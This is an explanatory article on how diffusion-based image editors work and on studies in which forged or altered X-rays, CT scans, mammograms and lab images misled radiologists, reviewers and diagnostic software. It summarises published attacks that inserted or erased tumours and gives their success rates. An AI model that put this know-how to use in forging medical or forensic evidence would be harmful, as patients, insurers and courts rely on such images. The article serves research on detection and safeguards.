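# Semantic Image Editing and the Integrity of Medical and Forensic Evidence

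## What is semantic image editing, and how does it change one object in a picture?

Semantic image editing means changing what a picture shows, such as an object, a lesion or a face, with a generative model, a program that has learned to make new images from a very large number of existing ones. The user usually types an instruction or marks a region, and the program returns a picture in which only that thing looks different. The term is a few years older than the tools most people now use. *Semantic Image Synthesis via Diffusion Models* (2022) used it for adding and erasing objects with a label map, a diagram that assigns every region of a photograph to a category such as road or tree. The researchers altered the diagram and their model generated pixels to match, whereas users can now describe the change in ordinary English.

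Most such edits are harmless, such as tidying holiday photographs and product shots. Editing a chest scan, a photograph of a dented car or a police photograph of seized goods can cause trouble because someone will base a decision on the picture. Whether the edit changed only the requested object then matters, and that depends on how the editor works.

### Retouching, enhancement and full synthesis

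People retouched photographs long before computers existed. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on an editor from the company Black Forest Labs, distinguishes traditional from generative image processing. In traditional processing, a user changes pixel values directly or applies geometric and photometric changes under explicit control. Generative processing synthesises new content that fits the scene. A retoucher who removes a scar by hand typically copies skin from elsewhere in the same photograph, whereas a generative editor generates new skin. Both edits falsify the photograph, but the generative one takes seconds and requires no skill.

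Enhancement is meant to make an existing image clearer, for instance by sharpening it, removing noise or upscaling it. A fully synthetic image has no underlying photograph because a model generated the whole frame.

Two existing schemes make these distinctions differently. IPTC (2024), the news industry's technical standards body, publishes a vocabulary for labelling how a picture was made. It has separate entries for plain camera capture, edits by people using non-generative tools, and algorithmic changes that leave the main content alone, such as sharpening. It also has separate labels for pictures made with generative AI and pictures edited with it. Because the labels depend on the tool used, a photograph is labelled "Edited using Generative AI" even if someone used a generative model only to correct blur.

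European Union law considers the effect of an edit. From 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act obliges companies that provide generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The law firm Paul Weiss notes an exclusion for systems that assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the input. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) interpret the article and, according to another firm, Stephenson Harwood, exempt standard editing that does not change substance or meaning. For medical images, an edit's effect on meaning is a better test than the number of pixels changed. Removing a small shadow from a lung changes few pixels but reverses the diagnosis, while brightening the whole scan changes every pixel and usually leaves the diagnosis the same.

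### When a picture is evidence

A picture becomes evidence when someone believes it records a real body, object or event and acts on that belief, for example by ordering a biopsy, paying an insurance claim or making an arrest. This depends on how the picture is used, so an X-ray that is evidence in a patient's record is only decoration in a hospital brochure.

Institutions have built routines around that reliance. Hospitals keep scans in DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard file format for medical images, which stores the picture with data such as the patient's name and the date. They store and send these files through a picture archiving and communication system (PACS). Police keep a chain of custody, the record of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. In court, the party offering an item (the proponent) must authenticate it, which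 means showing that it is what they say it is, and the party contesting it is the opponent. These routines are older than generative editing and mostly protect a file once it has been stored, so they offer much less protection against a photograph that a claimant altered at home before submitting it.

People who rely on pictures can make two kinds of mistake. They may accept a false image, so that a surgeon operates on a tumour that never existed or an insurer pays for damage that an editor painted on. Or they may reject a true one, so that a jury disbelieves a genuine photograph of an assault. Lawyers call it the deepfake defence when a party tries to cause the second mistake by claiming that real evidence is AI-made. Guarding harder against one mistake tends to make the other more common. For example, an insurer that rejects every doubtful photograph stops more fraud but also refuses more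 honest claimants.

Alterations reach the record through deceit, carelessness and automatic processing. *M3Dsynth* (Zingarini, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2023), a study of manipulated lung scans, lists insurance fraud, falsified research data, and political or terrorist aims as possible motives for tampering with medical images. Careless alterations occur when a person asks an editing program to tidy or label a picture and does not notice that it has changed more than that, as happened with a photograph of seized drugs that police in Westbrook, Maine, published in 2025. Automatic processing happens without any request. Phone cameras commonly merge several frames into one before the owner sees anything, a practice common enough that IPTC has a label for it. Most of that merging is benign, but it leaves the photographer without an unprocessed original for comparison.

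### How a diffusion model fills a marked region

Inpainting fills part of an image with newly generated content that fits its surroundings. A mask marks which pixels the editor may change. Until about 2022, many of the best inpainting programs were generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In *RePaint*, Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues (2022) observed that GANs did well at extending a background over a removed object but struggled when the gap had to hold something meaningful. Their method used a diffusion model, and many current tools still use the method's central step.

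A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. To train one, researchers add random noise to real images and have a neural network estimate the noise they added. The noised image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,e$$

where

- $x_0$ is the original image, written as a long list of pixel values;
- $x_t$ is the same image after $t$ steps of noising;
- $e$ is the noise, with one independent random draw for every value, from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1;
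- $a_t$ is a number between 1 and 0 that sets how much of the original survives at step $t$.

At the start, $a_t$ is 1 and the formula gives the original picture. As $t$ grows, $a_t$ falls towards 0, until almost only noise remains. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, which keeps the spread of the values roughly steady as noise replaces the picture.

If a pixel has the value 0.8 at a step where $a_t$ is 0.25, the weights on the pixel and the noise are 0.5 and about 0.87. If the noise drawn for this pixel is 1, the noised value is 0.4 + 0.87 = 1.27. A network that estimates the noise correctly can reverse the calculation, (1.27 − 0.87) / 0.5, and recover 0.8. Real estimates are imperfect, particularly when the picture is mostly noise, so the program removes a little noise at a time and makes a new estimate after each step. If it starts from pure noise instead of a noised photograph,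 the same procedure produces a new picture that resembles the training images.

Inpainting adds one rule. Let $m$ be the mask, with the value 1 where the editor may change the picture and 0 elsewhere. After every step the program assembles the next, slightly cleaner image from two parts:

$$x_{t-1} = m \odot x^{\text{gen}}_{t-1} + (1-m) \odot x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$$

The sign $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The term $x^{\text{gen}}_{t-1}$ is the model's output for that step, and $x^{\text{orig}}_{t-1}$ is the real photograph, noised by the first formula to the level the step requires. The combined image therefore has generated content inside the mask and the noised original outside it. (Lugmayr and colleagues use 1 to mark the region to keep, which only swaps the two terms.) The network receives this combined image at the next step, so the surrounding tissue or brickwork shapes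 what it generates in the gap. At the last step $a_t$ is back at 1, so the noise term vanishes and the known region matches the original exactly. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (2026) describes this property for filling in the dead region of a particle-energy detector.

The plain version of this rule can produce a fill that doesn't fit the picture. In one *RePaint* example, the program filled a hole in a photograph of a dog with fur that matched the coat's texture but made no sense there. The mismatch arises because the program adds noise to the known pixels without regard to what the model has just generated. To correct this, *RePaint* adds noise back to the combined image and denoises it again several times, which gives the model repeated chances to make the filled region match its surroundings in content as well as colour.

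The procedure does not recover what the gap once held. The model generates one of many plausible fillings, and a second run from different noise gives a different one. That can be acceptable in research. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Image Inpainting of Cell Distributions* (2023) used the same masked method to fill artefacts and missing parts in images of the human brain. But a pathologist who diagnosed from one of those filled patches would be relying on what the model learned about brains in general.

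In a CT scan (computed tomography, a stack of X-ray slices through the body), the mask is a volume. Zingarini and colleagues took a 32-millimetre cube from a real lung scan and blanked the inner 16-millimetre cube. They then had two GANs and a diffusion model each fill the blank, either adding a large nodule of the kind that suggests cancer or replacing a large nodule with a smaller one. Each model conditioned its output on the surrounding real tissue, so the new tissue joined the old without an obvious break.

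### How a written instruction steers the result

A mask fixes where the change happens. For the words to fix what appears there, developers train the model on images paired with captions. A language network turns the caption into numbers, and the denoising network receives these together with the noisy image, so its estimate of the noise depends on the words. Many systems then amplify the effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the text and one without, and the program combines them:

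$$e_{\text{used}} = e_{\text{none}} + w\,(e_{\text{text}} - e_{\text{none}})$$

The term in brackets is the direction in which the words change the picture, and the weight $w$ sets the strength of that change. The weight is usually greater than 1, which amplifies the change, but Batifol and colleagues note that guidance can produce over-saturated images.

Editing requires the model to take account of an existing picture too. *SR-Edit* (2026) distinguishes three families of method:

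- Partial noising adds noise to the photograph and then removes it under the new text. Broad layout tends to survive and detail tends not to.
- Inversion works out a path of noise from which the model would have produced the photograph, then changes the denoising along that path.
- Trained editors learn a direct mapping from a source picture and an instruction to an edited picture.

Batifol and colleagues built the editor FLUX.1 Kontext by taking a model that generated pictures from text and training it further on millions of examples, each consisting of a source image, an instruction and a result. The program cuts the source photograph into tokens, each representing a small patch in compressed form, and appends them to the noisy tokens of the new picture. An operation called attention lets every token draw on all the others and on the words, which is how a face or a coat carries over from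 the old picture to the new one. The noising follows a straight line, $(1-t)$ times the image plus $t$ times the noise, and the network learns the direction from the image to the noise. Otherwise the method works as described above. An edit at 1024 by 1024 pixels takes three to five seconds.

In this design the whole output starts as noise, including the parts nobody asked to change. The program uses the photograph as a reference and copies none of its pixels, so how faithfully the unchanged parts reappear depends on how much of the photograph's detail reaches the generator. Some recent editors feed the photograph through the vision component of a chatbot-like model, but *BLIP3o-NEXT* (2025) points out that the resulting representations often lack fine pixel-level information. The paper adds a second route that carries more visual detail, and finds that using both routes gives the best consistency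 with the source.

Adding a mask does not necessarily restore the guarantee that an edit stays inside the chosen area. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide, which in 2026 covered the company's GPT-Image-2.5 models, describes masking as "entirely prompt-based", meaning that the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. In the masked update described earlier, by contrast, the program enforces the mask at every step.

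### Why a request to change one thing can alter everything

Most current editors run diffusion on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, which takes far less computing than running it on pixels. An autoencoder, a pair of networks, compresses the image into this much smaller array of numbers and later expands the array back into pixels. *Order within Chaos* (2026) gives the usual sequence for inpainting: encode the photograph, apply the masked update to the latent at every denoising step, and decode the result. The mask limits changes within the latent, but the decoder recomputes every pixel, so the finished picture also changes outside the mask. *Preserve the Hard, Regenerate the Rest* (2026) describes the small errors this causes in regions that were supposed to stay the same, and how they grow larger where the picture shows small, rare objects. This matters in radiology because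 much of what a radiologist looks for is small and rare.

Latent masks are also imprecise. Bradbury and Zhong (2025), in *Your Latent Mask is Wrong*, examined the autoencoder of the FLUX models, which shrinks each side of a picture eightfold, so a mask in the latent cannot follow an outline finer than eight pixels. When they slightly changed one position in the latent for pictures 256 pixels wide, half of the effect fell within about 16 pixels and 90% within about 105, with a faint remainder spread over the whole frame. The standard way of masking latents therefore produced halos at the mask's edge and, in one of their examples, degraded the background far from the masked region. *FlashEdit* (2025) explains that attention can also cause leakage because it relates every part of the image to every other part, so a strong signal from the edited region can spread into regions that a precise mask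 was meant to preserve.

Instruction editors that repaint the whole frame can also make changes nobody requested, and these sometimes matter to a doctor or an investigator. *Rethinking Where to Edit* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows an editor that beautified a person without being asked and, in another picture, moved an elephant. Smoothing the skin in a photograph of a bruise or a rash would remove the finding.

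Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do DiT Editors Drift?*, isolated the effect by instructing four editors to change nothing. They gave each editor 120 pictures and fed its output back in ten times. They scored structural similarity (SSIM) to the originals, where 1 means identical. On photographs, FLUX.2 ended between 0.70 and 0.81, depending on the subject, Alibaba's Qwen Image 2.0 between 0.43 and 0.46, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 between 0.42 and 0.54. An editor built on Stable Diffusion 3 scored 0.03 or less, so its pictures had almost nothing in common with the originals. In the two editors whose internals they could inspect, the researchers found that repeated encoding and decoding by the autoencoder added a fairly stable error, while the generator caused most of the growing drift in colour, tone and overall structure. Even a careless user would normally run fewer than ten rounds,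 so these figures describe a tendency, and the change from a single edit needs to be measured separately.

OpenAI has acknowledged the same behaviour in a mass-market product, its 2025 image model gpt-image-1. When users complained in a developer-forum thread titled *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, the company's support account confirmed that this was a known limitation, which the older DALL-E 2 did not share. According to a reply in a second thread, *Gpt-image-1 problems with mask edits*, masked edits could affect nearby areas or sometimes regenerate most of the image. Later models preserve the rest of a scene better, but in its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide*, current in December 2026, OpenAI still advises developers to composite the edit into the original if part of an image must stay pixel-identical. Researchers now grade preservation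 separately. One test in *GEditBench v2* (2026) compares only the regions outside the instruction's scope, regardless of whether the edit succeeded.

### One object in a 512 by 512 picture

Suppose a colour picture measures 512 by 512 pixels and contains an object that fills a 64-by-64 square. The object covers 4,096 of the 262,144 pixels, or 1.6%. Each pixel has three colour values, so the picture holds 786,432 numbers, and 12,288 of them belong to the object. An editor can remove the object in three quite different ways.

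With a strict mask, the program generates new content for the square by any method, then puts the original pixels back everywhere else. Only the 12,288 numbers inside the square can change, and the other 774,144 match the original bit for bit if the file is saved without lossy compression. Saving it as a JPEG alters values across the whole picture. *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to Qwen-Image-Edit, which otherwise changes the entire picture, and everything outside the mask matched the original exactly.

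A latent model of the Stable Diffusion type encodes the same picture as a 64 by 64 array with four numbers at each position, 16,384 in all. The object occupies 8 by 8 of those positions. Even if the mask protects every other position perfectly, the decoder must rebuild the picture's 786,432 numbers from those 16,384, and it cannot do so exactly. Batifol and colleagues measured this loss by encoding and decoding 4,096 photographs without editing them. They used the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a decibel scale of pixel difference on which higher means closer to the original. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder reached 25.0 decibels, a typical error of about 14 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The FLUX autoencoder, which keeps sixteen numbers per position instead of four, reached 31.1 decibels, or about 7 steps.

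Full regeneration produces new values for all 786,432 numbers, using the photograph as a guide. Jiang and colleagues ran 1,053 single edits through Qwen-Image-Edit at this picture size and compared the regions outside the human-drawn masks with the originals. They measured 12.1 decibels, a typical difference of roughly 63 steps out of 255. The measure compares pixels position by position, so a slight shift or zoom of the whole scene lowers it sharply even when a viewer would see little difference. The editor also did better at 1024 by 1024, the resolution it was built for, reaching 22.3 decibels (about 20 steps) on a subset of 160 edits.

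| Route | Numbers the program writes anew | What happens outside the object | Typical error there, on a scale of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict mask, original pixels put back | 12,288 (1.6%) | Identical to the original | 0 |
| Latent model, no pixels put back | 786,432 (100%) | Slight changes everywhere, more near the mask | About 14 for Stable Diffusion and 7 for FLUX, from the autoencoder alone |
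| Full regeneration from an instruction | 786,432 (100%) | A new rendering of the scene | About 63 at 512 pixels and 20 at 1024 |

The gap between the autoencoder and regeneration rows is approximate because their figures come from different sets of photographs. A strict mask protects only what lies outside it, so someone has to draw it in the right place. When Jiang and colleagues used software to draw the masks in pictures where a face or some text needed protecting, masked edits still altered the protected face or text 48% of the time.

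The average pixel change is a poor guide to the harm an edit does to evidence. Suppose an edit using the strict mask replaces a lesion with healthy-looking tissue that differs from it by 60 steps. The change covers one sixty-fourth of the picture, so its root mean square over the whole frame is 60 divided by 8, or 7.5 steps. The FLUX autoencoder changes a picture by almost as much, 7 steps, when nobody has edited anything. Comparing each file with its original would therefore rate the two about equally changed, although only one hides a disease. Comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if any bit of a file changes, would not distinguish the two either, because both would differ from the original's. Distinguishing them requires localisation, which means finding the part of the picture that changed. This is easy with the original at hand and much harder from the traces an edit leaves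 behind.

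## Can altered or invented scans mislead radiologists and diagnostic software?

Comparing a scan with an untouched copy would expose an edit immediately, but radiologists rarely have one. Since 2018, researchers have tested how well radiologists do without such a copy by mixing altered or invented scans with genuine ones. In a blind reading, doctors diagnose the images without knowing that some are false, which shows whether the false content changes the diagnosis. In an informed reading, doctors know that some images are false and try to identify them.

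Some papers score readers with the area under the curve (AUC). If a reader rates how suspicious each image looks, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen genuine image. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1. AUC can also measure how well readers tell cancer from healthy tissue.

### Experiments from 2018 to 2021

Becker, Jendele and colleagues (2018), in *Injecting and removing malignant features in mammography with CycleGAN*, trained a CycleGAN on 680 mammograms to make healthy breasts look cancerous and cancerous ones look healthy. A CycleGAN is a pair of GANs that learns to turn one kind of image into another and back again, and it redraws the whole image instead of a masked region. Three radiologists, who knew only that a computer had changed some of the images, viewed 30 modified and 30 original images, each 256 pixels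 square, and rated how likely each was to show cancer. The researchers scored the ratings against the patients' real condition, so a radiologist misled by the edits would score lower on the modified images. The strongest reader's AUC fell from 0.85 on the originals to 0.63 on the modified images, a drop just short of statistical significance. The other two did about as well on both sets and could not tell the modified images from the originals.

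A second round used images of 512 by 408 pixels. This time the edits lowered all three readers' AUC for detecting cancer, from 0.77–0.84 to 0.59–0.69. But the larger images showed grid-like artefacts, and the readers identified the modified ones with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.97. By then they knew the results of the first round and roughly which artefacts to expect, so the higher resolution may not fully explain how well they detected the edits. Clinical mammograms have a far higher resolution than either set, and Becker and colleagues did not think the technology was good enough yet for an attack to be imminent.

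In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) changed much less of the image. Their program refilled the blanked centre of a small cube of lung tissue in a CT scan, a method Zingarini and colleagues also used later, and left the rest of the scan unchanged. One network, trained on nodules 10 to 16 millimetres wide, added fake cancers. Another, trained on nodules under 3 millimetres, replaced large nodules with harmless-looking tissue.

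Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience diagnosed 80 complete scans, spending about ten minutes on each. The researchers had added nodules to 30 of the scans and removed them from another 30. The remaining 20 were genuine, half of them with cancer, and the radiologists made one mistake in total on those. Counted by patient, they reported cancer in 89 of 90 readings of scans with added nodules and missed it in 81 of 90 readings of scans with nodules removed. The paper's text gives average success rates of 99.2% for adding cancer and 95.8% for removing it, but its introduction gives 99% and 94%, so the figure for removal is uncertain by a few points. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy.

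The team then told the three radiologists about the tampering and gave them 20 more scans. The warning helped with added nodules, which now fooled them 70% of the time according to the paper's results section, or 60% according to its introduction. It hardly helped with removals, which still fooled them about 90% of the time. In 30 chances to spot a removal, they succeeded twice. Removing a nodule leaves ordinary-looking tissue, so even a suspicious reader doesn't have the visible cue that a fake nodule provides.

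The quality of the generated tissue mattered. When the researchers used a program to paste in real nodules cut from other scans, one of the radiologists recognised all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

*Jekyll* (Mangaokar, Pu and colleagues, 2021) went back to redrawing the whole image, but penalised its network in training whenever the result stopped resembling the same patient. The fakes were chest X-rays, 256 pixels square, in which a healthy person's heart appeared enlarged. Three resident physicians, none of them a radiologist, read 150 X-rays without knowing that 50 were fakes. A majority of the three saw disease in 80% of the fakes and in 88% of the genuine X-rays that showed the condition, a difference that could easily be chance. After learning about the fakes, they tried to separate 50 of them from 50 genuine diseased X-rays and were right 50.3% of the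 time, no better than guessing. The researchers had left out weaker fakes, showing the doctors only those that a disease classifier rated as more than 80% likely to show the condition.

Specialists reading larger images did better, but their results varied widely. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) gave four breast radiologists and one trainee 436 mammograms at 1728 by 1408 pixels, half of them with inserted or erased cancers. The readers caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The reader with 14 years' experience caught the fewest, and one with seven years caught the most.

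In an earlier session of the same experiment, the five readers judged 100 mammograms without being told that all were genuine, and accepted between 53% and 92% of them as real. Being asked whether the images were real led some readers to reject genuine ones. Training had mixed results. After the readers studied 100 real images beside their altered versions, two caught more fakes, two stayed about the same, and the trainee's detection rate fell from 44% to 27%. Two readers also became more likely to reject genuine images.

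Other researchers tested entirely synthetic scans. In *Realistic High-Resolution Body Computed Tomography Image Synthesis* (2021), ten radiologists sorted 300 CT images into real and synthetic with 59.4% accuracy. In *DeepFake knee osteoarthritis X-rays from generative adversarial neural networks deceive medical experts* (2022), 15 radiologists and orthopaedic surgeons did the same for knee X-rays with 61.35% accuracy. For all of these early experiments, the researchers had to train GANs on medical images themselves, but by 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot for an X-ray.

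### The 2026 study in *Radiology*

Tordjman and colleagues tested 17 practising radiologists on 264 X-rays between April and August 2025 and published the results in *Radiology* in March 2026 as *The Rise of Deepfake Medical Imaging*. The radiologists came from 12 centres in the United States, France, Germany, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates and had up to 40 years' experience, according to *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that owns the journal. One set of X-rays contained 77 images made with ChatGPT's GPT-4o and 77 genuine ones, from several parts of the body. The other contained 55 chest X-rays made with RoentGen, a diffusion model that Stanford researchers built to generate them, and 55 genuine ones.

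Before they knew what the study was about, the radiologists rated the quality of the images in the ChatGPT set and gave diagnoses. The researchers then asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, and seven of the 17 answered that some images were AI-generated. The widely reported 41% is this share of radiologists, not a share of images.

The researchers then told all 17 readers what they were looking for and had them sort the X-rays into genuine and generated. They were right 75% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On the RoentGen set the average was 70%. The press release gives 62% to 78% as the range of scores on that set, but the paper's abstract gives those figures as the confidence interval around the average, so individual scores probably varied more widely.

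Radiologists' years of experience made no difference to their scores. Those who specialise in bones and joints did better than the rest, perhaps because many of the giveaways were in the bones. Tordjman described over-smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines, lungs that were too symmetrical, and clean fractures that often broke only one side of the bone.

Four multimodal language models, chatbots that accept pictures, did the same sorting task on the ChatGPT set. GPT-4o, which had made the fakes, scored 85%, GPT-5 83%, Llama 4 Maverick 59% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. On the RoentGen set, the models' scores ranged from 52% to 89%. None caught every fake in either set. Newer models have since replaced all four, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

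The radiologists' diagnoses may matter more than their ability to spot fakes. The urgent-care journal JUCM reports that they identified the clinical finding correctly about 92% of the time on both the fake and the genuine X-rays. The generated fractures looked real enough for doctors to diagnose them as fractures.

Every false image in this study was fully synthetic, so no reader had to find an altered region in a real patient's scan. The results show that a person with a chatbot can produce an X-ray that many radiologists accept as real, which matters for insurance claims and lawsuits where the claimant supplies the image. The study did not measure how often a doctor would miss a change to a scan already in a hospital's archive. Edits may be harder to spot, because an edited scan keeps the real patient's spine and lungs, including the irregularities that the generated X-rays lacked. But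 an edit has to match the tissue around it, and comparison with the patient's earlier scans may expose it.

### Edits to real scans

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared wholly invented X-rays with altered ones in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They collected 320 chest X-rays showing one of four conditions (an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, fluid around the lung or pneumonia) and 320 normal X-rays from patients of the same sex and similar age. Two general-purpose image models, OpenAI's gpt-image-2 and Google's gemini-3-pro-image-preview, then made two versions of each diseased case, one from a written description alone and one by using the description to add the disease to the matching normal X-ray.

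Four certified radiologists looked at the images one at a time and judged whether each was real. They caught 56.1% of the X-rays made from text alone and 34.0% of those made from a real X-ray. For gpt-image-2, they caught 30.2% of the X-rays made from a real one. They also flagged 7.6% of the genuine X-rays as fake. Detection was more than a third lower for images made from a real X-ray, which supports the expectation that edits are harder to see. However, the edited images' structural similarity to the starting X-ray averaged 0.68 for the OpenAI model and 0.61 for Google's, so the models had redrawn much of the picture along with the disease. A strict mask would have kept more of the original, and the experiment did not test how well radiologists detect edits made that way.

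When a reader accepted one of these edited X-rays as real, the researchers showed it again beside a genuine X-ray of the same disease and asked which was generated. Readers chose correctly 79.1% of the time for the OpenAI model and 84.4% for Google's, compared with 50% for guessing. The genuine X-ray came from a different patient, so readers were not comparing the edit with its original, but seeing real texture and noise beside the fake still helped.

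A few smaller tests had similar results. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray. One radiologist and one trainee rated 800 of its images and judged 93% realistic. The tool also made changes that were not requested. When asked to add a different condition, it enlarged the heart in 35% to 50% of cases, and in 92% when the condition was fluid in the lungs, which often goes with heart failure. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician reading emission tomography scans (a group that includes PET) found 26 of 30 inserted lesions but could not tell them from real ones (AUC 0.49). With a single reader, the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so a slight ability to tell them apart remains possible. The 16 radiologists in *Evaluating normative representation learning in generative AI for robust anomaly detection* (2025) rated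 AI-reconstructed brain scans as only marginally less real than genuine ones.

### Photographs and laboratory images

Clinical photographs have received less attention, and most studies of them concern teeth. In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* (2026), dentists, students and laypeople found it hard to tell AI-made smiles from real treatment results, although the researchers had used one short request and did not refine the output. The study showed only nine images. *Human perception of AI-generated post-treatment orthodontic facial images* (2026) tested "after" pictures that ChatGPT had produced for three patients on a single day in 2025. In *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance Between Real and AI‐Generated Orthodontic Treatment*, Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues also found that people had limited ability to tell the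 two apart, and that they rated the AI-generated faces as more attractive and more employable. Such images could mislead patients who choose a clinic from its before-and-after pictures.

In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to edit 52 published images so that each appeared to show a different experimental result. Some were western blots (strips on which dark bands show how much of a protein is present), and others were photographs of tumours grown under the skin in laboratory experiments. Twenty-four researchers with doctorates and peer-review experience sorted the 104 originals and forgeries with 50.5% accuracy. They caught 38.5% of the forgeries and wrongly rejected the same share of the originals. The team made an average of five to ten attempts per image and discarded the failures,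 so the results apply to images a patient forger could submit, not to the tool's average output.

### What edited scans do to diagnostic software

Edited scans mislead diagnostic software for the same reason they mislead doctors who don't know about the editing, which is that the image itself shows the false result. Mirsky and colleagues tested the program that had won a million-dollar lung cancer competition in 2017. It reported cancer in all 30 scans with added nodules and missed it in 26 of the 30 with nodules removed. Zhou and colleagues trained their own program on mammograms, then tested it on altered versions of 363 images it had classified correctly. It reversed its answer in 251 cases (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 where a cancer was erased and 209 of the 319 where one was inserted.

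An older kind of attack changes a diagnostic program's answer by adding noise too faint for people to see. The attack fails when a radiologist checks the scan and finds that the program's answer does not match it. Mangaokar and colleagues point out that a generated lesion misleads both the radiologist and the program, so they agree and nothing prompts a second look.

Adding a disease to a scan can also change a diagnostic program's estimates for unrelated conditions. Cooke and colleagues saw this in every model they tested when they inserted one finding into normal chest X-rays. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, shifted the estimate for a hernia. The models had apparently learned that sick patients tend to have several conditions at once.

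Chatbot-style models can fail in the opposite way, by reporting a lesion that has been removed. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used inpainting to erase the lesion from 219 images, including colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays and brain scans. They asked nine commercial models whether the finding was present. On the untouched images, the models were right 82.9% to 88.8% of the time. After erasure, they still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images.

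A model might also answer "absent" merely because it notices signs of editing. To rule this out, the researchers made a control version of every image, in which the same tool filled a patch of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion alone. They then calculated

$$G = A_{\text{erased}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

where $A$ is the share of images on which the model answered "absent" or referred the case. A model that relied fully on the lesion would score 1, and one that took no notice of it would score 0. The nine scored between 0.27 and 0.47. Some erasures may have left part of the lesion behind, so specialists read a sample of 36 and accepted 20 as clean. On those the models still reported the finding 43.3% of the time.

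This does not make the models resistant to tampering, because they also reported findings on 9.0% to 30.9% of images that had never contained a lesion. That suggests they answer partly from the question and the surrounding anatomy, so a hospital could not treat a disagreement between such a model and a radiologist as a sign that someone had removed a tumour. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on edited images, and its rate of false reports on images with erased lesions dropped to 9.6%. But it did no better than the original model on unedited colonoscopy frames with and without a polyp from the same patients.

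### Why a reader who is not asked rarely checks

When researchers asked doctors after a blind reading whether anything had looked unusual, most had not suspected a fake. Ten of the 17 radiologists in the *Radiology* study had not noticed the generated X-rays. Of the three radiologists in Mirsky's study, one mentioned some noise near one removed nodule and the others reported nothing odd. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that the cause is inattentional blindness, the failure to see something obvious while concentrating on another task. A radiologist searching for large nodules has little reason to study the grain of healthy-looking tissue.

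In *When expertise fails* (2026), 31 dermatologists looked at one AI-generated photograph of vitiligo, a patchy loss of skin colour, alongside three real ones. Residents spotted the fake more often than senior dermatologists did, mostly by intuition. Once the researchers revealed the answer, the senior doctors could name the biological inconsistencies in the picture, which shows that readers can have the necessary knowledge and not use it. One image of one disease cannot support a rule about seniority, but the result fits the *Radiology* finding that experience did not help.

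*AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) reports that 76% of the radiologists in the *Radiology* study did not know that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. Scans normally reach a radiologist through the hospital's own system, under a patient's name, in response to a colleague's request. Wang and colleagues observe that in routine work people often assume where an image came from without verifying it.

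Checking every scan by eye would be a poor use of radiologists' time. Suppose, for illustration, that one scan in 1,000 has been altered, and that radiologists catch 34% of edits and wrongly flag 7.6% of genuine scans, the rates Wang and colleagues measured. In 100,000 scans, they would catch 34 of the 100 altered ones and flag about 7,600 genuine ones. There would be more than 200 false alarms for every altered scan caught, and each false alarm would delay a patient's care. Wang and colleagues conclude that inspection by eye is unlikely to be enough on its own, and recommend technical safeguards such as digital signatures. The RSNA press release on Tordjman's study also recommends signatures, along with training doctors to recognise fakes.

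### How far the experiments carry over to practice

| Study | Readers | Share of false images shown | Image format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues | 3 radiologists | About half | Mammograms reduced to 256 by 256, then 512 by 408 pixels |
| Mirsky and colleagues | 3 radiologists | 75% blind, 50% after the warning | Complete CT scans |
| Mangaokar and colleagues | 3 resident physicians | 33% blind, 50% after the warning | X-rays reduced to 256 by 256 pixels |
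| Zhou and colleagues | 4 breast radiologists and a trainee | 50% in the mixed sessions | Mammograms reduced to 1728 by 1408 pixels |
| Tordjman and colleagues | 17 radiologists | 50% | Fully synthetic and genuine X-rays |
| Wang and colleagues | 4 radiologists | 80% | X-rays cropped square and exported from the hospital system |

The clearest weakness is the small number of readers. Mirsky and colleagues argued that three were enough because their radiologists agreed closely with one another, but that agreement was about diagnosis. Success at spotting fakes ranged from 29% to 71% among Zhou's readers and from 58% to 92% among Tordjman's. With that much variation, an average over three or four readers could easily be far from the true average.

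Hospitals see fakes at far lower rates than those in the table. Readers who meet a fake every second or third image get practice and stay suspicious, so the informed readings probably overstate how well a warned radiologist would do in routine work. Studies that show only the researchers' best forgeries are biased in the other direction. Shrinking and exporting the images could bias results either way, since it removes fine detail in which an artefact might show, and also detail that a forger would have to get right.

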